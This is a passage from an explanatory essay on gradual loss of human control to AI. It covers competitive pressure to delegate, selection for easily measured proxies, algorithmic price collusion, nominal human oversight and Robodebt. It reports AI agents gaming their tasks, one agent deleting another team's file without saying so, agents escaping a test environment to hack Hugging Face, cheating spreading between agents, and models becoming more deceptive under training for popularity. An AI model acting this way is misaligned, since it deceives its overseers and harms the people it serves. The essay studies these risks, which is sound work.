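Ngo doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive. He acknowledges the case that economic ties between the United States and China make war less likely, and he credits people who rely on economic reasoning with predicting how AI would spread through society. He admits that nobody has a precise theory of what economics leaves out. Without one, it is hard to say how much efficiency a company or a country should give up to stay independent.

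### Evidence that rivalry drives delegation

People seem to take more risks when they are afraid of losing a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but also built up a risk that only the participant who chose it would bear. The researchers varied the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) but kept the competition the same. They found that unsafe choices could come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as from a taste for risk. But unlike most organisations, the participants had no boards, lawyers or customers to restrain them.

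For *Humans in the Loop* (2026), Armstrong and Shah's team at MIT interviewed people leading AI projects at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025. The companies were mostly large and well established, in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Many feared that start-ups would use AI to take their business, and this pushed them to experiment quickly. Executives at one large insurer, which the study calls Lambda, ordered an internal AI platform in April 2023 and wanted it ready by 1 May. Some companies also had a motive other than competition. They assumed that their employees would use AI tools anyway, so they provided the tools to make that use safer.

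Companies were eager to experiment with AI, but they didn't rush to remove people. Lambda's AI team received more than 300 proposals in 2023 and selected about thirty. After roughly a year of experiments, companies tightened their budgets and wanted a return. They mostly used AI for single tasks or small groups of tasks, and workers moved from doing those tasks to supervising them. Armstrong and Shah also found that companies used AI in very different ways, and concluded that employers still have a lot of choice. Strong competitive pressure should eventually make companies in the same industry more alike.

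These interviews contain little about agents, which the companies began to discuss only near the end of the study. Armstrong and Shah saw them as an incremental advance on older software that carries out fixed sequences of clicks. More capable agents could make it cheaper to do without supervisors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. They also cite Salesforce, a business-software company, which replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. These cases show that companies will replace people on a large scale, but they don't show that competition forced them to.

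There is less evidence that companies which hold back are losing. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, cites a 2025 report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, despite investment of nearly $40 billion. Companies may keep spending because they expect later gains or because they are afraid of being left behind. Either way, a company that had spent nothing would hardly have been at a disadvantage then. Research on older technology gives some support to the idea that holding back hurts a company. Armstrong and Shah mention studies in which companies that adopted robots and other automation tended to grow, and they note that companies without robots may decline as those competitors get stronger.

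In financial markets, companies have already delegated decisions that people can't check one by one. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. The crash shows how fast delegated decisions can go wrong together, but not that competition led companies to delegate them.

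In a hypothetical military example from Critch, two hostile countries each build a system to detect attacks and promise to answer any attack with total destruction. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, people watch the system under public orders to retaliate whenever it reports an attack. A single false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the countries' threats already commit the people watching to retaliate.

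### What holds delegation back

Companies have reasons to keep people involved even when a rival doesn't, and most of them amount to a higher c in the two-firm game. MFS, an investment firm in Armstrong and Shah's study, worried that AI errors would damage its clients' trust. It planned to let AI draft proposals for new clients and have its experts correct them. A technology company, called Zeta in the study, used a language model to sort customers' questions but not to answer them, because nobody could predict exactly what it would write. Simpler software sent a standard reply to each type of question.

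Regulation has a similar effect. Some manufacturers in regulated industries want a person to inspect parts even when a computer-vision system also inspects them. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to prepare applications for new medicines but still needed an expert who knew what a good application looked like. Liability also raises c, because a company that must pay for its AI system's mistakes has more reason to catch them.

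A company may also want to keep people in charge of decisions so that they keep gathering information. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses earlier work by Athey and colleagues, who showed that staff have less reason to gather information when AI usually makes the decision. If that information is valuable enough, the company may do better by leaving the decision to people, even when the AI predicts more accurately.

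Several of these costs could fall as AI becomes more reliable, and countries may weaken their regulations to attract business, as they do in version 1c of Critch's story. In the two-firm game, the resulting delegation would be hard to reverse. If both firms start with oversight, they keep it until c drops below 4. Once both have delegated, neither will return to oversight on its own unless c rises above 5. A rule that sets c at 4.5 could therefore preserve human oversight where firms still have it, but not restore it after both have delegated.

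## Harmful results that nobody planned

Competition gives organisations a reason to hand work to AI systems. People can then be harmed even if no person or program intended it. This can happen through selection, when an organisation keeps whatever scores best on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It can also happen through interaction, when several systems react to one another and produce a result that none of their owners chose.

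### Easy and hard goals

Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which is about selection, starts with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and search for whatever makes him vote for her. Both methods work for any goal that is easy to measure within a short time. It is harder to help Bob figure out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. No quick test shows whether the help succeeded, so the helper has to understand why the advice is good.

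Christiano lists five pairs of goals that are easy to mistake for each other.

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

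Institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure over goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well.

At first, pursuing the easy goal often serves the hard one. Police who prevent burglaries also reduce the number reported. The two goals conflict once the easiest way to lower that number is to stop people from reporting burglaries. Christiano thinks the same would happen to companies, whose profits would eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies would try to use their returns to change the world, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. Laws would seem to address real problems while making those problems harder for people to see.

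In Christiano's account, people would limit the damage for a while by spotting failures, choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. This would work until society became too complex for human reasoning to manage. People would then use trial and error to fix the proxies too, and that needs a measurable goal of its own. There might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. A country that slowed down would fall behind, and appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals.

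### How selection can favour misleading advertisements

Choosing advertisements by how well they sell could make them more misleading, even if neither people nor programs plan it. Suppose a shop has a program write 1,000 advertisements, and 100 of them contain a mistake that makes the product sound better than it is. The shop shows each advertisement to the same number of people and keeps the 100 that sell the most. If it keeps 28% of the misleading advertisements and 8% of the honest ones, it ends up with 28 misleading advertisements and 72 honest ones. The misleading share has risen from 10% to 28%.

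Next, the program writes 1,000 new advertisements in the style of those 100, and the shop selects again. If a misleading advertisement is still 3.5 times as likely as an honest one to be selected, misleading advertisements make up 58% of those selected in the second round and 83% in the third. In general, if misleading advertisements are r times as likely to be selected, each round multiplies the ratio of misleading to honest advertisements by r.

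The program only imitates earlier text, and the shop only compares sales. Nobody has to know which advertisements are false.

Stricter selection makes the effect stronger. If sales of both kinds of advertisement follow bell curves of the same width, the figures above imply that keeping only the best 10 of the first 1,000 would leave a set that is about 46% misleading after one round. This fits Christiano's worry about machine learning, which makes it easy to produce many candidates and discard nearly all of them.

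But selection can also remove misleading advertisements if the shop measures success differently, for example by subtracting returned goods from sales. If this made misleading advertisements half as likely to survive as honest ones, their share would fall from 10% to about 5% in one round.

### Hendrycks's evolutionary argument

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, traits pass from one generation to the next, and the differences affect how many copies each individual leaves. AI development meets all three conditions, because companies build many versions of a system, base new versions on old ones and drop those that do badly.

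Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. Agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people may be more likely to survive. If so, selection could produce influence-seeking systems that nobody asked for.

However, which traits spread depends on who chooses the AI systems. Wolves became dogs because people kept the tame ones, and customers may likewise drop an AI system that works against them. Hendrycks's argument therefore holds only if the people who choose AI systems overlook the harmful traits, or profit from them while others are harmed. The shop with the misleading advertisements meets both conditions, since it can't see which claims are false and the people harmed are its customers. But a company whose AI accountant steals from it is harmed itself, so it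 has a strong reason to look for the theft and replace the accountant.

### Would people notice?

The blogger Grue_Slinky uses a historical example to object to Christiano in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving a wide class of optimisation problems. He used it to optimise his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failures he settled for a common-sense diet. Meanwhile he and his contemporaries applied the new methods very successfully to other problems.

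Grue_Slinky doesn't claim the objection is decisive, but it shows that a powerful optimiser with a bad proxy can be harmless when its user sees the result and can ignore it. Dantzig's case was easy, though, because the diets were absurd and he would have had to eat them himself. A false claim about a phone case, by contrast, looks ordinary and doesn't hurt the seller.

Clarke thought AI could make it harder to catch people who tamper with a measurement. Such people tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, a system American police used to track crime. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine-learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing people one by one needn't hide anything, though a single system that replaced a whole institution might. Another commenter doubted that programs are easier to inspect than people, arguing that we can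 better understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's program showed someone a particular post, especially since the editor can answer questions.

Shah also questioned whether a flawed proxy is always worse than what it replaces. Clarke had given the example of American police programs that predict crime and are biased against people of colour. Shah wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, prefer the alternative of more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing such programs today could entrench them, or encourage the use of similar ones later, when the systems are more capable and the stakes are higher.

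### Training language models to win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment that resembles the shop's. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. A third language model played these people, each with a different biography. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

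The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of contests against their untrained versions. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

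| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

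Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article gave a toll of at least 78.

The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce falsehoods without foresight, because the training rewarded each message only for its immediate success. The size of the effect is less certain. The largest increase, 189% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, was a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's 14% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to about three sales pitches in 1,024, which is within the noise, since three checks of the untrained pitches gave results ranging from 1.76% to 2.54%. The abstract reports this 14% increase alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the sales gain comes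 from the simpler training method, under which deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of a biography. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but election disinformation stayed flat and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

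El and Zou point out that real users might reduce the problem, because they can use outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. In the shop example, this would lower r. Llama's posts became more accurate even without such checks, so selection for popularity doesn't always favour false claims.

Companies that provide AI can also refuse such training. When El and Zou tried to train a model for the election task through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked it. The service had no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

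### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Developers train AI agents partly by rewarding them for results, and they often use an automatic check to decide whether an agent has succeeded. An agent that passes the check without doing the job properly earns the same reward, so training strengthens that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, tested how often 20 models cheat in this way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

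In the results, published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates from the same test for three other models: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

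Leading models still game their tasks, but how often probably depends a lot on how their developers train them. Among Google's models alone, the rate ranges from 8.0% to 62.8%. This supports the objection to Hendrycks that the people who select AI systems can reject those that behave badly, at least when they can detect the behaviour.

Models also cheat outside Gray Swan's scenarios. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's tests of what models can do. Cheating can also affect outsiders. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents needed considerable planning ability to do this, but their aim was to get a better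 score.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see their teammates' earlier work. When they knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any earlier work existed. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

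After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Seeing another agent's work was enough to spread cheating, even if no agent set out to corrupt its neighbours. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

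### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Interactions between programs can cause harm even when each program does its job well. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing. If two shops sell the same lamp, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the other, which should push the price down towards cost. Both shops would earn more if they kept the price high, but agreeing to do that is usually illegal. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it is hard to apply to programs that arrive at high prices without one.

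Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each had 15 prices to choose from and could see the prices that both firms had charged in the previous period. There were therefore 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, the program kept an estimate of how much profit would follow in the long run. At first it chose prices at random, and over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. After each choice it updated the estimate:

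new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning, and the discount factor δ sets how much weight the program gives to future profit. The researchers usually set δ to 0.95, so a dollar of profit in the next period counts as 95 cents now.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with a quantity they call the average profit gain:

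Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In this formula, π is the average profit per firm once the programs' behavior has stabilized, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms priced like a single monopolist. If each firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly pricing, a profit of $185 means a gain of 85%. Across all the learning settings the researchers tried, the gain was between 70% and 90%. It averaged 85% with two firms in the setting they studied most closely, 64% with three and 56% with four.

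To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, for example from a typical 1.78 to about 1.54. Both programs then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the original level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced price cut lost money overall. Nobody had designed the programs to punish a price cut, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

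### Why the discount factor matters

Punishment deters a program from cutting prices only if the program gives enough weight to later profits. Suppose each firm earns $10 per period while prices are high. A firm that undercuts its rival earns $15 for one period, then $7 in each of the next two periods during a price war, and then $10 again. It gains $5 at once and loses $3 twice. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two losses count as 3 × 0.95 + 3 × 0.95², or about $5.56, which is more than the $5 gain. With a discount factor of 0.35, they count as only about $1.42, so the price cut is profitable.

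The simulated programs followed this pattern. As Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor, the profit gain fell, and at 0.35 it was only 16%. Most of that could be an artefact, because the limited list of prices could produce a gain of about 12% by itself. The gain rose slightly when they lowered the discount factor further, which they suspect is because it also affects how fast the programs learn. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish anyone, also gained little.

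These programs are therefore narrow but not myopic, though they still fall well short of strategic planning.

An important limit is that, with middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average before their behavior stabilized. That would take about 590 days for a shop that changed its prices once a minute, and more than 2,300 years for one that changed them daily. But Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier, and they deliberately chose programs that learn slowly. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation first.

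### High prices without punishment

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that prices can be high without punishment even when every firm is maximising its profit. Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain through reward and punishment, and believe that high prices without punishment mean some firm is failing to maximise profit.

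In the main model, two sellers have no production costs, and in each round whoever charges less makes the sale. Seller A goes first and installs a "no-regret" program. Whatever the rival does, such a program's average shortfall per round, compared with charging the best single price throughout, shrinks towards zero over many rounds. Seller B then chooses a pricing method to suit a market where A's program is already running. B's method may be as simple as picking prices at random with fixed probabilities, without reacting to A.

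For example, suppose customers will pay at most $100, and B charges $100 in 40% of rounds, $50 in 40% and $25 in 20%. If A charges $24, it wins every sale and earns $24 per round. Charging $49 wins 80% of sales and earns an average of $39.20 per round, while charging $99 wins 40% and earns $39.60, so A's program learns to charge $99. B then makes the sale whenever it charges $50 or $25, and earns an average of $25 per round. Customers pay about $65 on average, although competition should have pushed the price close to zero.

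B could earn more for a while by always charging $98, but A's program would then learn to charge $97, and B would have to cut its price too. B's fixed mixture of prices prevents this by making a high price A's best choice. B makes no threat, since it uses the same mixture whatever A does.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved a similar result for any no-regret program. Both sellers earn a substantial part of the monopoly profit as long as B's method earns at least as much as choosing prices at random would. The paper's numerical results suggest that prices could reach at least 74% of the monopoly price.

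Competition between programs doesn't always lead to high prices, however. If both sellers use common kinds of no-regret program, in which each responds to the rival's average behaviour so far, prices fall to the competitive level. High prices therefore depend on one seller committing to a program and the other adapting to it. A regulator who inspected either program separately might find nothing objectionable.

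These mathematical results assume two sellers who can observe the probabilities behind each other's prices, and customers who buy the same amount at any price up to the maximum. Sellers in a real market might have more reason to lower their prices, for example because some customers would otherwise buy nothing.

### Petrol stations and language models

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that seemed to have adopted it increased their profit margins, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

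One would expect that pattern if the software had weakened competition. If it had only estimated demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. But the researchers had to infer which stations used the software, and one can't tell from prices alone whether punishment or some other mechanism kept margins high.

Language models may reach high prices without the long training that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the models' instructions substantially changed how high prices went. The researchers also found signs that the models kept prices up partly to avoid a price war. A shop owner with no thought of collusion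 could therefore tell a model to pursue long-run profit and get high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also mention an experiment in which language models divided a market between themselves.

Some researchers doubt that such results apply widely. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) argues that price signals probably aren't enough for firms to collude when they disagree about what a collusive arrangement should look like, as different firms often would. Calvano and colleagues tested this in their simulation by giving one firm lower costs than the other. When its costs were a quarter of its rival's, the profit gain fell from 85% to 71%, so collusion weakened but did not end.

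Pricing software can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that landlords' software makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts tempt cartel members to undercut one another when they expect high demand.

### The flash crash

American market regulators reconstructed the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). An investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second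 period the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced new pauses for individual stocks. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to charges that included placing fake orders that day. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed, but he hadn't designed the chain reaction between other people's programs.

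### Whether the harm lasts

None of these harms permanently took control away from people. The stock market recovered most of its losses the same afternoon. Rent-setting software has been harder to deal with, but the US Justice Department sued RealPage, one of its largest makers, in 2024. In both cases people could see from prices that something had gone wrong, and they had institutions with the power to act. Christiano's account leads to a permanent loss of control only if people can no longer tell that a measure is misleading, or can no longer do anything about it.

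Clarke looked to history for changes that people couldn't undo. In one example, the Māori lost much of their control over their future after British colonisers arrived in New Zealand. Each chief needed guns because other chiefs were getting them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first. But the British eventually turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, so the loss also involved an opponent who could plan.

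No opponent planned the agricultural revolution. Clarke notes that farming arguably made human life significantly worse, yet it lasted because it was more productive and because people lost the skills to go back to hunting and gathering.

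## When human oversight exists only in name

An organisation that delegates decisions to AI often keeps a person formally in charge of them. In the bank described earlier, for instance, an AI system assesses loan applications and a loan officer has the final word. She has real control over a decision only if four conditions hold:

1. She knows what the system is deciding and why.
2. She has time to judge the decision.
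3. She can change it.
4. Changing it doesn't cost her too much.

If one of these fails, her control is nominal, because she still has the authority to overrule the system but can't use it well.

Delegating more to the system threatens all four. More applications leave her less time for each. The system may combine hundreds of details into a score that nobody at the bank can explain. If she rarely assesses a loan herself, she may lose the skill to work out a better answer. And she has to justify herself to her manager when she overrules the system, but not when she agrees with it.

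The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a similar problem on the scale of a whole society, which it calls "passive" loss of control. It separates this from "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or they could oversee the systems but have too little incentive to do so.

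The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control in general as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues changed the last part, so that regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the newer wording to plan for emergencies. Neither definition requires the AI to resist. The newer one also fits dependence better, because a government might know how to switch off the AI systems that run its hospitals and pensions but be unable to bear the consequences.

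### One reviewer and a growing stream of decisions

Suppose the loan officer has seven hours a day for reviews and a proper check takes 20 minutes, so she can properly check 21 applications a day. The AI system gets 2% of applications wrong, and she catches 90% of the errors in the applications she checks properly. The table shows what happens as the bank receives more applications.

| Applications per day | Time for each | Share she can check properly | AI errors per day | Errors that get past her |
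|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 minutes | 100% | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 210 | 2 minutes | 10% | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,100 | 12 seconds | 1% | 42 | 41.6 |

If an officer checks m of the n applications that arrive and catches a share d of the errors in those she checks, then e(n − dm) errors get through, where e is the system's error rate. When n is much larger than m, her work hardly changes the result. The bank would need 100 officers to check all 2,100 applications, and a competitor that skipped the checks would save 100 salaries. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work on a scale "far too fast, large and complex" for people to oversee closely.

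A more accurate system would make fewer errors, but their rarity would make them harder to watch for. At an error rate of 0.2%, the officer would come across one about every 24 working days.

The bank could use software to choose which applications she sees. If 20% of those applications contained errors, she would catch 3.8 errors a day instead of 0.4, but about 38 would still get through. She would also depend on the software to show her the right cases.

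She could do much better by checking the system instead of individual decisions. In a week she can check 105 applications picked at random. She should find about two errors if the system gets 2% wrong, and about nine if its error rate has risen to 10%. She would probably notice such a change within a week or two, however many applications the bank received. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop", because the person sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Someone "in the loop" approves every decision, and someone "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong. Being over the loop can give a person real control over a system, as long as somebody acts on what she finds, but it doesn't help an applicant whose loan the system wrongly refused.

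### Do reviewers catch the errors they see?

People may catch fewer than nine errors in ten because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine didn't flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 aviation study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations that they wouldn't have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

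Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct the system's mistakes when doing so took a little more effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Most of the nine tested people on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and many of the participants were online workers paid to finish quickly. When experts did tasks that resembled their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

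That is good news for a loan officer who reviews 21 applications a day, but one who reviews 2,100 has about as much reason to hurry as the online workers did, whatever her expertise.

Organisations can also design reviews to reduce the bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. But an officer who has to assess every application herself saves no time by using AI. Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

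Loss of skill is harder to fix. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away routine work but leaves people responsible for the rare cases it can't handle, so they face the hardest cases with the least practice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) applies her analysis to AI. People may not notice the problem, either. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a subject well when they had learned the least.

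### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused great harm with a program far simpler than a language model. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government had hoped to use AI, but data scientists at the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough, so the government used a fixed set of rules instead.

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used these rules to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The correct benefit depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The program took income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over the fortnights they covered and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the person didn't explain the difference, the department demanded money.

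Suppose someone was out of work for half a year, claimed benefits and correctly reported no income. She then earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other half, or $26,000 in total. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits and to owe money.

The department had good reason to expect such errors. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated manually, according to a 2023 summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A person overseeing a whole system can judge it from a sample like this, but the department went ahead anyway.

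Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the government removed people from the process so that it could pursue as many cases in a week as it previously had in a year. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the scheme pursued them.

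The four conditions failed in different ways for different people. Recipients often didn't know how the department had arrived at a debt because the letters didn't explain it, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Staff could see problems but couldn't change the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her superiors in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns.

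That year the minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. This brought a person back into the process but left the faulty method in place. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for about 52% to 66% of debts.

Senior officials had the information, the time and the power to end the scheme, but they were under strong pressure to deliver savings. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. When the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme in 2017, officials at first withheld that advice and then misled him about it. In 2018 a law firm sent the government further draft advice, but the officials responsible never had it finalised.

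### Why the government stopped

Robodebt ended because the people it pursued could go to court. An appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the government neither appealed the tribunal's important March 2017 ruling nor changed the scheme. In 2019 two welfare recipients, Ms Masterton and Ms Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. The government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging, but Ms Masterton's case led it to ask the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, for an opinion. That opinion, delivered in September, made the scheme very hard to defend. In November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

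The following year it reduced all debts based on averaging to zero. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at $565 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to $548.5 million.

No program resisted any of this, and the minister could stop the averaging by giving an instruction. Robodebt is therefore evidence that oversight in name only can let a simple system harm hundreds of thousands of people for four years, but not that people lose control permanently. Officials who hid what they knew bear much of the blame. The government reversed course because independent courts, a clear legal requirement and its own lawyers made the scheme too hard to continue.

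In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded large repayments over small mistakes, even though officials reviewed cases personally. The authority used a program that scored applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in 2021 that officials who checked the high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores. Dutch courts also upheld the harsh repayment rules for years. Parents, journalists and members of parliament exposed the scandal through persistent work, and the government resigned in January 2021.

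### Disempowerment in conversations with a chatbot

People who use a chatbot for personal advice usually have to judge its answers alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how this can go wrong, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from a week in December 2025. The lead author works at Anthropic, and two of the others also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

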